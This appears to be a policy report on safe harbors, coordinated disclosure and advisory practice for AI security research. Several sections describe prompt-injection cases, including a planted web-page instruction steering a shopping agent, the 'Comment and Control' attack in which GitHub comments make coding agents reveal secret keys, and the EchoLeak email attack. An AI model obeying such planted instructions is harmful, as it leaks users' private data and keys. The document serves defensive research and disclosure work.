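When Longpre and colleagues made their proposal in March 2024, the terms of most leading AI companies prohibited much of the research they wanted to protect. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most details to keep the researchers anonymous, but described how Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its image generator had a plagiarism problem. Their wider account of researchers' fears came from informal discussions among people who had chosen to do this work, so, as they acknowledged, it left out anyone the legal risk had already deterred.

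Some companies offered safe harbor at the time, but usually only for conventional security problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so she could not be sure of protection until the company had judged her work.

The paper proposed two commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, the company would not sue researchers who followed its disclosure policy, and it would not be the sole judge of their good faith. Under a technical safe harbor, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, let anyone it suspended appeal, and reinstate those suspended wrongly. Researchers would have to respect other people's privacy and keep vulnerabilities confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

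One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. The authors replied that protection would depend on what people had done, which a company or court could examine afterwards. This works well for lawsuits but less well for decisions about account access, because a vendor that sees a suspicious series of prompts has to decide at once whether to let them continue. The authors therefore suggested that universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse.

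More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In response to an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", but Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous.

Piao and colleagues found a safe harbor clause in most of the policies they studied that mention AI, but these clauses vary in what they protect. IBM treats research that complies with its policy as authorised, promises not to pursue legal action and waives any terms that conflict with its standard for good faith. Anthropic's policy, as CyberScoop described it in January 2026, covers testing whose sole purpose is to find a reportable vulnerability, and researchers may do only the minimum needed to reasonably prove that it exists. A researcher planning hundreds of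 trials to measure a success rate would be wise to ask Anthropic first.

The technical safe harbor has made less visible progress, as Google's warning about disabled test accounts illustrates.

### HackerOne's four commitments

In January 2026, HackerOne introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard set of protections that its customers can adopt. It had offered a similar framework for conventional software since 2022. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guide explains that new programmes get the conventional version by default but must opt in to the AI version. A badge on each programme's page shows researchers which protections apply. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, organisations that adopt the AI version make four commitments.

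Companies that adopt HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research recognise good-faith AI research as authorised activity, which addresses the central question under the CFAA. The safe harbour covers more than conventional security testing. It includes research into unintended outputs, ways around safety measures and a model's general behaviour, so the study of the recruitment assistant could qualify. But adopting it does not add systems to a programme's scope. If the company has listed its chatbot but not its email agent, the agent remains out of scope.

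Some companies agree not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. HackerOne advises that a company should not withdraw this protection retroactively or decide alone whether someone acted in good faith. If the two sides disagree, it advises them to look to common practice in security research. Longpre and colleagues wanted a similar approach to replace the company's sole discretion.

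The third commitment is a limited exemption from restrictive terms of service. Without it, a company could invite researchers to test its safeguards while its usage policy prohibited the prompts they would need. The exemption applies only to authorised research. The commitments listed by Help Net Security do not include a promise to keep accounts open, so an automated system could still suspend a researcher's account.

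Finally, the organisation supports the researcher if a third party pursues a claim over authorised research, though the announcement does not specify how. IBM's own policy is more specific, committing the company to make it known that it authorised the work. Such a statement could help a researcher show that she acted in good faith, but it would not stop the lawsuit or pay for her lawyer.

### When an agent uses another company's website

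HackerOne's framework applies only to AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. This is a serious limitation for agents, which are often useful because they can work with other companies' services.

Suppose a vendor has adopted the framework for a shopping agent. A researcher plants an instruction on a web page on her own server and asks the agent to read the page. The test involves only her server and systems the vendor controls, so the safe harbor should cover it. If she puts the same text in a product review on a real shop's website, she also needs the shop's permission, which the agent's vendor cannot give. Other shoppers' agents might also read the review.

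The researcher could run into the same problem without posting anything on the shop's website. If the instruction on her own page makes the agent place a false order with the shop, the shop has a complaint against her even though the vendor welcomed the test. Federal prosecutors might regard the work as good-faith research, since their policy is not limited to one company's computers, but the shop could still sue.

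The limitation may also matter inside a single product, because many companies build assistants on a model that another company runs. The assistant's vendor can waive its own terms, but probably not the model developer's.

GitHub offers partial protection for research that affects third parties. Before it shares even anonymous details of a report with an affected company, it notifies the researcher and obtains the company's commitment not to take legal action against her. It shares her name only with her written permission. This helps after she has submitted a report, but it does not authorise her to test the other company's systems.

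### What emulation changes

A researcher can avoid many of these problems by replacing a real shop with a mock website, or a real mailbox with an invented one. The remaining risks depend largely on where the model runs.

| Set-up | Whose computers the test reaches | Whose terms apply |
|---|---|---|
| Live agent on live websites | The vendor's and the website owners' | The vendor's and each website's |
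| Copy with mock tools, using the vendor's model online | The vendor's | The vendor's |
| Copy with mock tools and a downloaded model | Only the researcher's | The model's licence |

If a researcher emulates everything except the vendor's online model, a hijacked agent can only send a fake appointment to a fake attacker, so no website owner or stranger is involved. But the prompts still go to the vendor's computers, and the vendor may see what looks like an attempt to steal private data because it can't tell that the mailbox is fake. It could suspend the researcher's account, which would also interrupt her other projects. Before she starts, she should therefore check that the vendor's safe harbor covers direct use of the model and not just the finished product.

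Downloading a model removes the risk of suspension, and Longpre and colleagues gave this as one reason Meta's Llama models were popular among researchers. A licence can still impose conditions. Llama 2's, for example, ended a user's right to the model if its outputs became part of intellectual property litigation.

Copyright law can also apply to how a researcher builds an emulated copy of a product. Writing her own mock mailbox doesn't bypass any technical locks, but decrypting the vendor's application to see how it works might. Existing protections may cover her if she does this for security research, but may not if she is studying bias, even though the copy never connects to a live service.

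## Where does a report go when several companies share the flaw?

A vendor's disclosure policy covers its own products, but a flaw in an AI agent often concerns other companies too. One company may have trained the model and another built the application around it, while outside developers wrote the plugins (add-ons that give an agent new abilities). Rival agents may have the same flaw. Companies rarely pass reports to one another, so the researcher usually has to work out who needs to know and contact each of them.

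### Who can fix what

Suppose a planted instruction makes an assistant send a stranger the user's dental appointment. The model's developer could train the model to resist such instructions more often, which would help every product built on it but probably wouldn't stop the attack completely. The assistant's vendor could require the user's approval before any message goes out. That would protect this product's users even when the model follows the instruction, as long as they read what they approve. If the calendar plugin shares a year of appointments when the assistant needs only one day, the plugin's author could limit the damage by making it share less. A rival that uses the same model should at least test its own assistant.

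Each of these companies needs to know exactly what the researcher tested. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, through a programming interface or inside other companies' products. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer needs to know the model, its version and how the user reached it, and also where the user was, because laws differ between places. Most reporting forms either have a field for the model's name and nothing else, or leave the other details to a free-text box.

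Some shared parts are conventional software rather than AI. According to BeyondMachines, the security researcher Ari Marzouk found more than 30 vulnerabilities in over ten AI coding products and traced them to the way agents use features of the underlying code editors. His reports led to 24 CVE identifiers and advisories from several major vendors, which suggests that the vendors fixed their products separately even though the vulnerabilities had a common cause.

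Companies can also disagree about whose problem a flaw is. In August 2026, the security company Pillar Security told Anomaly, which makes the coding agent OpenCode, that a malicious outside server could run code on a developer's computer. Anomaly replied that such servers were outside its threat model, the set of attacks it tries to defend against, but it released a patch on 28 September. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw*, Pillar considered the patch insufficient because the crucial step was to update a component that OpenCode had taken from elsewhere. The component's maintainers could fix their own code, but OpenCode's users would benefit only after Anomaly adopted the fixed version and users installed it.

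### Plugin4Shell, from May to October 2026

Four competing coding agents shared a vulnerability called Plugin4Shell: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. The agents requested the reviewed version of a plugin but did not check that they had received it, so someone who controlled the plugin's source could substitute different code. That code could access whatever the employee running the agent could access. Air Security, which found the vulnerability, sells products that protect companies from unsafe plugins.

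Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) and Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* together give this chronology:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Air found the vulnerability and built working demonstrations against all four agents |
| June | Air reported it to all four vendors |
| 16 June | Anthropic released the fixed version of Claude Code, and confirmed the fix to Air a day later |
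| 4 August | Google confirmed that it was retiring Gemini CLI and would not patch it |
| 12 August | Air verified OpenAI's fix for Codex |
| 17 September | Air published its findings, with Copilot still unpatched |
| 27 September | Digital Matters looked for a fix in Copilot's public change log and found none |

Copilot's status had not visibly changed by early October. Digital Matters still listed no fixed version when it published its article on 6 October.

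The difficulty of the repair probably does not explain why the vendors' responses varied so much. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the fix as a single line that compares the code the agent received with the code it requested. But each vendor had to add that line to its own agent. ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* points out that the AI model was not at fault, so retraining it would not have helped. The marketplaces that review plugins could not guarantee a solution either, because the missing check has to run on the user's computer. Honest plugin authors could protect their accounts against theft, but that would not stop attacks by malicious authors.

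GitHub told reporters that its own hosting service blocks the substitution. Air agrees but, according to ilsoftware.it, objects that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts, some of which allow the substitution. A company that installs plugins only from GitHub faces much less risk than one that also uses other hosts, but Anthropic and OpenAI evidently thought the agent should make the check in either case.

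Google's decision left a different group exposed, the people still using Gemini CLI. Google had moved consumer users to a newer product, Antigravity, in June, and it advised these people to switch too. Antigravity doesn't use the plugin mechanism that the attack exploits. Anyone who stays on Gemini CLI remains vulnerable indefinitely, so the report would help them most by prompting a clear warning to switch.

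Much of what is publicly known about Plugin4Shell comes from Air, which told readers that customers of its own products were unaffected. The patches support Air's central claim, especially OpenAI's patch, because the Codex change log mentions a new check on plugin versions. Air's evidence on how easily attackers can take over a plugin is harder to verify. Air says it found 925 add-ons that attackers had taken over from their original maintainers, and that these had reached 134,000 agents.

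Vendors have also responded differently to other shared flaws. The security company Wiz reported one called GhostApproval to six makers of coding assistants. Amazon, Cursor and Google rated it high or critical and fixed it, according to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools*. AISLE, another security company, had a better result with a flaw it found in the code editors Cursor, VS Code and Google Antigravity, all of which now have a fix. Sending a report to every vendor gives each a chance to act, but they may disagree about how serious the flaw is.

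### What a coordinator adds

Air informed the four vendors itself. It could easily identify them because it had tested their products by name. A researcher who has less time, or who doesn't know which companies use a flawed component, might turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which looks for the right contact at each company and helps the parties agree on when to publish. It can also spare the researcher from negotiating alone with several large companies. CERT/CC cannot make a vendor write a patch, so it might have obtained a clearer public answer about Copilot but no fix.

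The parties in such a case can be at different stages. On 13 August, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed Plugin4Shell, Google had declined to, Microsoft had released nothing and Air had not yet published. *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022) proposes a protocol for disclosures that involve several parties. The protocol treats a case as a set of formal states, so that a coordinator can track where each participant stands and what should happen next.

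AI adds the problem of finding the participants, as CERT/CC discovered with its note on gradient descent. CERT/CC staff have since handled enough AI cases for Householder and colleagues to publish *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems* in 2024. But according to Longpre and colleagues, AI researchers are even less likely than software security specialists to know that coordinators exist.

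CERT/CC's reporting form has some advantages for a shared flaw. It accepts reports about any company's product and lets the reporter stay anonymous. It also has a field for whether she has published the finding or is about to, so the recipients know how urgently they need to act. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only CERT/CC's and Google's collected that information. The form is fairly long, with 13 required fields.

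Gold Eagle, a US clearinghouse, handles bugs that AI systems find. This task is related to handling flaws in AI products but is not the same, since an AI system can find bugs in software that contains no AI.

### Proposals for reporting a flaw once

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) makes three proposals. The first is that researchers use a standard report and follow common rules of conduct, so that vendors can reproduce and assess findings more easily. The second is that vendors open disclosure programmes with a broad scope and a safe harbor. The third is shared infrastructure to distribute each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

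The third proposal matters most for shared flaws. Even if every vendor had an excellent disclosure programme, a researcher who found a weakness in ten models would still have to submit ten reports. HackerOne took part in a workshop on these questions led by Stanford, MIT and Princeton. Cohen and Sherrets later argued in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that the methods companies use to manage software vulnerabilities could be adapted for AI.

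At the DEF CON 32 hacking conference, organisers tried the flaw-disclosure process that Cattell and colleagues proposed. Participants received a detailed model card, submitted statistical evidence through a dedicated platform and could have an independent panel rule on disagreements. Longpre and colleagues regard the event as proof that the process can work at scale. But it was a single event with rules prepared in advance, so it offers little evidence about how rival companies would behave when they share an unpatched flaw.

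### Twelve reporting systems and 49 experts

FLARE-AI is an attempt to build the missing reporting infrastructure. Its developers first compared 12 existing reporting systems. Four belong to AI companies (one to Anthropic, one to Google and two to OpenAI) and accept reports only about their owner's products. The other eight accept reports about any company's system. They include a US government agency, several public databases of AI failures, and coordinators such as CERT/CC.

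Only three of the 12 systems let reporters stay anonymous. Eight coordinate with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. Researchers had repeatedly asked Longpre's team where to report a flaw that affected several developers, and the answer was often to fill in several forms with much the same information.

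Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The rest came from coordinators, incident databases, bug bounty platforms and other groups. People who submit reports wanted a short form, but recipients wanted enough detail to act on. Security specialists asked for compatibility with CVE records, and child-safety experts worried that researchers might send illegal images as evidence.

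From the comparison and the consultation, the team identified five design problems, and built FLARE-AI to address them:

| Problem | Situation in existing systems | FLARE-AI's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Channels are hard to find | Many researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels | A directory of 15 reporting systems, with advice on when to use each |
| Scope and categories differ | Some accept only vulnerabilities, others only incidents that have caused harm | Accepts every kind of flaw and uses widely known lists of categories |
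| Forms collect different information | Forms have between 7 and 53 fields, and often omit details that vendors need | Six required fields and up to 30 in all, with questions that depend on earlier answers |
| Recipients rarely share reports | Researchers have to contact each company separately | One report in a standard format that can go to several recipients |
| Evidence may be illegal to possess | Few systems give guidance on child sexual abuse material | Directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities and does not accept the report |

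### How the form sorts and sends a report

The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers to the first two determine which questions follow. For example, someone reporting a chatbot that accidentally gives wrong medication advice does not have to describe an attacker.

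If Air had used the form for Plugin4Shell in June, when its own demonstrations were the only known attacks, it would have answered no, yes and no, and the form would have asked about a possible attacker. Air would then have named the four coding agents. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the affected systems, and the list may include developers, coordinators and incident databases. Air could have removed any of them before sending the report, or downloaded the report and contacted the vendors itself. FLARE-AI sends reports directly to the recipient's computer system or to its official email address. The reports have a standard structure, so the recipient's software can read and sort them automatically.

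This would have saved Air some paperwork, but Air already knew whom to contact. FLARE-AI would help more when a researcher knows which model misbehaved but not who else to tell. Even then, it may miss companies that use the model without saying so. Longpre and colleagues leave for future work flaws that spread through a supply chain, such as from a model to the products built on it.

There is little evidence yet of how well FLARE-AI works. In the consultation, security researchers used early prototypes to report real flaws they had already found. They complained about unclear terms and questions with no "unknown" option, and the developers made changes. Several organisations have promised to connect their systems to FLARE-AI. But the paper does not measure whether people report more flaws with it or whether vendors fix them sooner, and it leaves the reporting rate and the handling of reports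 to later research. The experts consulted came mostly from North America and Europe, so researchers elsewhere may encounter problems that the design does not address.

### Does wider sharing lead to more leaks?

Sending a report to more companies probably raises the chance that it leaks, if everything else stays the same. Suppose each recipient has a 2% chance (a made-up figure) of leaking the report, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 8% with four recipients and 33% with twenty. Leaks do happen. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI and security, noted that exploits for two serious vulnerabilities in PHP, a widely used programming language, were circulating the night before the patches came out. He attributed this to a leak in the coordinated disclosure process.

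Longpre and colleagues acknowledge the related danger that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract attackers. They say FLARE-AI does not keep one. Researchers can create and download a report without the server storing it, and they decide who receives it. This removes one obvious target, but any recipient could still leak their copy.

Telling only a few companies also carries a risk, because a patch can reveal the flaw too. OpenAI's change log mentioned the new plugin check, and a knowledgeable reader could probably have worked out the vulnerability from it and tried it on Copilot before Air published. If Air had told only OpenAI, Microsoft would have had no warning. Anthropic left its fix out of its release notes, which was safer for users of the other three agents but gave Claude Code users less reason to update quickly.

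A researcher can reduce both risks by sending the report in stages. It should go first to the companies that can fix the flaw, and to a coordinator if she needs one. Public incident databases can't fix the flaw, so reporting to them can usually wait until the embargo ends. FLARE-AI's suggested recipients may include those databases, so she would need to check the list before sending a report on an unpatched vulnerability.

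## When is a flaw made public, and how do users learn of it?

An embargo usually ends when the vendor releases a patch. If no patch arrives, many researchers publish after a deadline, which for about a decade was customarily 90 days. In November 2026, Anthropic and Google's Project Zero both announced much shorter deadlines because AI tools now help attackers find the same bugs. Users can still miss a published account of a flaw, especially if the vendor issues no advisory.

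### Where the 90 days came from

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, including other companies' products. According to Google Project Zero (2019), its researchers had previously spent over a decade letting vendors decide when to publish, and during that time many fixes took more than six months and some never came. A vendor that believes only the reporter knows about a bug has little reason to hurry, but the team had growing evidence that attackers were finding or buying many of the same bugs.

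Most vendors met the 90-day deadline. Google (2015) reported that vendors had fixed 85% of an early group of 154 bugs in time, although that group excluded bugs that were still unfixed. By July 2025, Project Zero had applied the deadline to 2,131 vulnerabilities and had published only 95 of them without a patch. These figures do not show how quickly vendors would have worked without a deadline. Project Zero observed that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years.

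Starting in 2021, Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gave users extra time to install patches. If a vendor released a patch on day 47, the team published the details 30 days later, on day 77. If the vendor missed the 90-day deadline, the team published the details immediately, unless the vendor had promised a patch within the next 14 days. In that case, the team could wait until day 120.

### The new deadlines

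Project Zero has now dropped the extra month. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) explains that the team will publish a bug 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

Project Zero gave several reasons. It now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it expects attackers to benefit from the same tools. Attackers can also work out a bug from its patch almost immediately, so withholding details for a month after the patch hides very little. With so many reports, the team no longer has time to negotiate with each vendor over whether a bug counts as fixed.

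Project Zero makes a few exceptions. Bugs that attackers are already exploiting fall under a separate Google policy with a seven-day deadline. Project Zero may publish early if the details are already public or if the vendor asks it to, and it may occasionally allow more time for hardware bugs.

Anthropic announced its own change on 16 November, three days after Project Zero. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* replaces the previous 90-day deadline with a target of 30 days for critical and high-severity bugs and 45 days for all others, for reports made from 1 January 2027. Anthropic may allow 14 more days if the people responsible for the software are making progress. If they do not reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the report to a coordinator.

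Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether a bug's severity should affect its deadline. Project Zero argues that severity has no effect on how likely attackers are to find a bug, so it gives every bug the same deadline. But severity affects how much damage attackers can do with the bug, which is a good reason to fix the worst bugs first. A practical advantage of Project Zero's rule is that nobody can gain time by arguing over a rating. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view of severity, so a maintainer who rates a bug as medium instead of high could gain 15 days.

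OpenAI sets no deadline. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), the company usually publishes only with the vendor's consent. It may publish without consent if attackers are exploiting the bug, if the vendor does not respond or act with appropriate diligence, or if publication is essential to protect the public interest. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that the company expected its models to find more bugs of increasing complexity, which might take longer to resolve. Anthropic and Project Zero also expect many more bugs but concluded that vendors should have less time. OpenAI wrote its policy more than a year earlier, when there was less evidence of how quickly attackers would use such models.

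All three policies cover bugs that the companies find in other people's software, but generally not reports about the companies' own products. A researcher who finds a vulnerability in Anthropic's systems comes under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, so she cannot assume that the 30-day target applies. OpenAI reserves the right to publish other companies' bugs when they are slow to respond, but a researcher in its bug bounty must wait for permission to publish even if OpenAI misses its 90-day target.

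### One unanswered report under three policies

Suppose someone reports a high-severity vulnerability in a calendar program on 1 March 2027. The program's maintainer never replies and releases no patch, and there is no sign that attackers have found the bug. The outcome depends on who reported it:

| Who reported the bug | When they seek a coordinator | When they publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 16 March | From 31 March |
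| Project Zero | No set date | 30 April |
| OpenAI | No set date | No fixed date |

Anthropic's dates are targets. OpenAI counts an unresponsive vendor as one reason to publish, so it could publish before Anthropic or Project Zero, but it could also wait indefinitely. Under the old 90-day deadline, Anthropic and Project Zero would both have published on 30 May.

If the maintainer had released a patch on 29 March, Anthropic would generally have waited 30 days, until 28 April, before publishing the full technical details. Project Zero would still have published on 30 April. In March 2028, however, Project Zero would publish on 31 March, two days after the same patch. A customer who installs updates once a month would probably still be running the vulnerable version then.

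Anthropic has not always kept to its deadlines. In June 2026, the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings that had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without publication. When Anthropic announced the shorter deadlines in November, it also gave maintainers 30 more days on serious bugs that were already overdue, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

### Does secrecy still protect users?

In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy received a private report of a bug in cohttp, a web library for the OCaml programming language. Somebody had found the bug with Claude Fable, an Anthropic model. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes posting a proposed fix publicly so that other programmers could check it. He expected the review to take a few days and the release to follow within a week or two. About ten minutes later, his own website began receiving requests that tried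 to exploit the same kind of bug. Users could not yet install the fix because he had not released it.

Madhavapeddy had also asked an AI model to look at the affected code, telling it only the general type of problem. The model found several related bugs, and his agent produced a working exploit against a server on his own machine in under a minute. He concluded that embargoes no longer delay attackers much, because an attacker who hears roughly what is wrong can have an agent find the rest.

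The timing of the requests suggests that the proposed fix prompted them, but one server's records cannot prove this, because automated scanners routinely try this kind of attack on websites. Since the proposed fix was public, the episode is better evidence for preparing fixes in private than for choosing a 30-day embargo over a 90-day one.

The right length for an embargo depends largely on how often attackers find a bug that nobody has mentioned in public. If the chance were 1% a day, a made-up figure, an attacker would have about a 26% chance of finding the bug within 30 days and a 60% chance within 90. At 0.1% a day, the chances would be about 3% and 9%. According to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, Anthropic reports that different people are finding the same bugs more often, but the passage ITPro quotes gives no rate.

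A shorter deadline only helps if it makes the fix arrive sooner. If the vendor needs 80 days regardless, publishing on day 30 reveals to every attacker a bug that perhaps none of them had found. Madhavapeddy cites an experiment in which Fang and colleagues gave an AI agent 15 known vulnerabilities to exploit. The agent succeeded with 87% of them when it had the public CVE descriptions, and with 7% when it did not. It used GPT-4, now an old model, so current agents probably need less help. Still, the result supports Madhavapeddy's point about rumours, and is also a reason not to publish a description before there is a patch.

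The evidence against waiting after a patch is stronger. In an Anthropic study described by The Decoder, the company's Mythos Preview model turned patches into eight working attacks before Microsoft's automatic update service would have installed the patches on a single device. The service takes seven days to reach 90% of registered devices. Attackers with a similar model would not need Project Zero's technical details, but defenders could use them to check whether the patch works.

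Most published bugs never lead to a known attack. Google's threat researchers saw attackers exploit one in 431 vulnerabilities disclosed between January and August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*. But attackers can move quickly. One group exploited a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of its disclosure, and five more had done so within a week.

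Researchers can also announce that a bug exists without explaining it. In a trial that began in July 2025, Project Zero named the vendor, the product and the date the deadline would expire within about a week of reporting a bug. Willis (2025) said the announcements would contain no technical details. One aim was to help companies that build on the affected product prepare for a fix. The announcements reveal much less than Madhavapeddy told his model, but an attacker still learns which product to search.

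Anthropic reveals less on its public dashboard. For each finding, it publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the details that does not reveal them. It names the affected project and type of bug only when the disclosure period ends. Anyone can then recalculate the hash and confirm that the details match those Anthropic originally recorded.

### Can maintainers keep up?

The main argument against shorter deadlines is the burden on the people who have to write the fixes, many of whom are volunteers maintaining open-source software in their spare time. Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models, in a message quoted by Walton (2026) in the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*.

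Open-source maintainers still had thousands of reports from Anthropic to deal with on 2 November 2026. According to its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) had by then reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them, and Anthropic knew of patches for 629, about 12% of the total. Some of the reports were only days old, so the 12% is not the share that maintainers fix within a deadline. Anthropic had also sent 3,225 of the findings without an independent check, and some of those may be mistaken.

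Cybersecurity researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up", ITPro reports. Natalie Silvanovich, a security engineer at Project Zero, replied that volunteer projects had taken less than 30 days to fix every bug her team reported to them in 2026, except one that took 31. This is good evidence that volunteers can fix a bug within a month when the report is well prepared. It doesn't show whether they could do the same for every report they receive, or what other work they postponed.

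Vendors raised that last problem with Project Zero before it set the schedule, warning that a strict deadline could make them fix the bugs it reported ahead of more serious ones reported by others. In explaining its old policy, Project Zero had already acknowledged that some vendors did this, and it hoped they would stop once more researchers set deadlines. But if every researcher sets a 30-day deadline, deadlines no longer help a vendor decide what to fix first when it has more reports than engineers.

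Vendors also told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose unfixed bugs while they were still improving their procedures, and that some companies might give up on a deadline they could not meet. Project Zero responded by introducing the change in stages. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys considered the vendors' objection fair but said that "the alternative was letting attackers set the deadline", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*.

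Reporters can take on some of the work. Anthropic includes a suggested patch where it can, and it tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many findings. In June 2026, the Linux Foundation and about 20 founding members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites, a shared security response team for critical open-source projects (disclose.io, *Policy Pulse*, July 2026).

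### What can a deadline achieve without a complete fix?

Plugin4Shell could be fixed by adding one line of code to each agent, so vendors could reasonably be given a deadline for a complete repair. A vendor cannot promise that its assistant will stop following planted instructions by 31 March, but it can take useful steps by then, such as requiring the user's approval before the assistant sends a message, removing a tool the assistant does not need, or warning users.

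Project Zero's new rule suits this situation better than the old one because the team no longer has to decide whether a bug counts as fixed before setting a publication date. If a vendor reduces an assistant's failure rate from six in ten to one in ten, Project Zero could publish that result without calling the flaw fixed or unfixed. The team also wants vendors to plan for protections other than patches, and some have begun to temporarily disable vulnerable parts of a program.

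Publishing prompt injection flaws carries more risk, however. Project Zero used to argue that publishing a few unfixed bugs gave attackers little help, partly because attackers usually needed to do much more work before they could use a bug, and partly because a patch normally followed soon after a missed deadline. Neither reason applies well to prompt injection, where the planted text may be most of the attack and there may never be a complete patch. Project Zero also noted that attackers who wait for published bugs prefer design flaws and other bugs that take little extra work to exploit.

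A researcher who waits for the vendor to fix a flaw completely may have to keep it secret forever. The researcher can instead tell users, when the disclosure deadline arrives, what could go wrong and which settings reduce the danger, while withholding the text that makes the attack work. This still gives attackers a hint, but it lets users decide whether to keep the assistant connected to their email.

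### Three rewards and no advisory

Aonan Guan, a security engineer, and two researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that planted instructions could hijack AI agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub. Guan called the attack "Comment and Control". The agents read comments and other text on GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, and instructions planted in that text made them reveal secret keys that give access to other systems.

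All three companies confirmed the findings. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic paid $100, GitHub $500 and Google $1,337. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of them issued a CVE identifier or an advisory. Users learned of the problem when Guan published his account.

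The small rewards do not mean the companies considered the flaw trivial. Anthropic received the report in October 2025 and raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 the next month. It blocked one of the tools its agent could use and added to the security advice in its documentation. Guan thought the attack would still work in principle with different wording, because the agent kept other tools it did not need, but he had not tested this fully. Google added instructions telling its agent to be more careful, but these did not reduce what a hijacked agent could do.

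GitHub first replied that the problem was a known issue it could not reproduce. It paid Guan in March 2026, but classified the flaw as a known architectural limitation. SecurityWeek and The Next Web report no explanation from Anthropic or Google for not publishing an advisory.

GitHub's description is accurate in that a patch to one agent will not stop language models from following planted instructions. But customers who know about a limitation can take precautions, such as keeping secret keys away from an agent that reads strangers' comments. They need such advice more when there is no complete fix, because they cannot rely on an update alone.

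### Hosted services and pinned versions

A vendor can update a hosted assistant for every user at once, but other AI products run on customers' computers or inside their automated systems. Customers often pin these products to a particular version so that an unexpected update does not break their work. That version stays in use until someone changes the setting.

The Next Web points out that customers who had pinned a vulnerable version of one of the agents may never have learned that they were exposed. An improved version does not help them unless someone tells them to change the setting. A CVE identifier would have let their security scanners find the old version, and an advisory would have prompted their security staff to look for it. A note in the product's documentation reaches only people who reread it.

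Users of a hosted assistant have less to do once the vendor has fixed it, but an advisory can still help them. If an assistant could have sent private appointments to strangers last month, users may want to check which messages it sent. A company may also have to tell its own customers about a leak. Google's threat researchers found that cloud providers often fix AI-discovered flaws without requesting CVE identifiers, so the public catalogue is incomplete for these services.

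The CVE Program's 2024 operational rules allow vendors to give such flaws an identifier. An organisation that assigns identifiers must not base its decision solely on the type of technology, and the rules list cloud services and AI as examples. A record can also carry a tag showing that the flaw exists only in a hosted service. But the vendor normally makes the first decision about whether its product has a vulnerability, so whether a flaw gets an identifier can depend on whether the vendor calls it a vulnerability or a limitation.

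By contrast, Microsoft published an advisory in June 2025 for EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a prompt-injection flaw in its hosted assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could use an email to make the assistant leak a company's private data without anyone clicking a link. Microsoft published the advisory even though it had already dealt with the flaw on its own servers and customers had nothing to install. EchoLeak and Comment and Control both allowed planted text to expose confidential information, so both would appear to deserve an identifier under NVIDIA's proposed test. Only EchoLeak received one, although customers with pinned versions of the agents affected by Comment and Control had more use for a warning.

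Customers cannot respond to every advisory. The number of new CVE records rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google's threat researchers, who advise organisations to focus on vulnerabilities that attackers are likely to use. An advisory about an AI agent is therefore more useful if it explains what access the agent must have for the attack to do serious harm.

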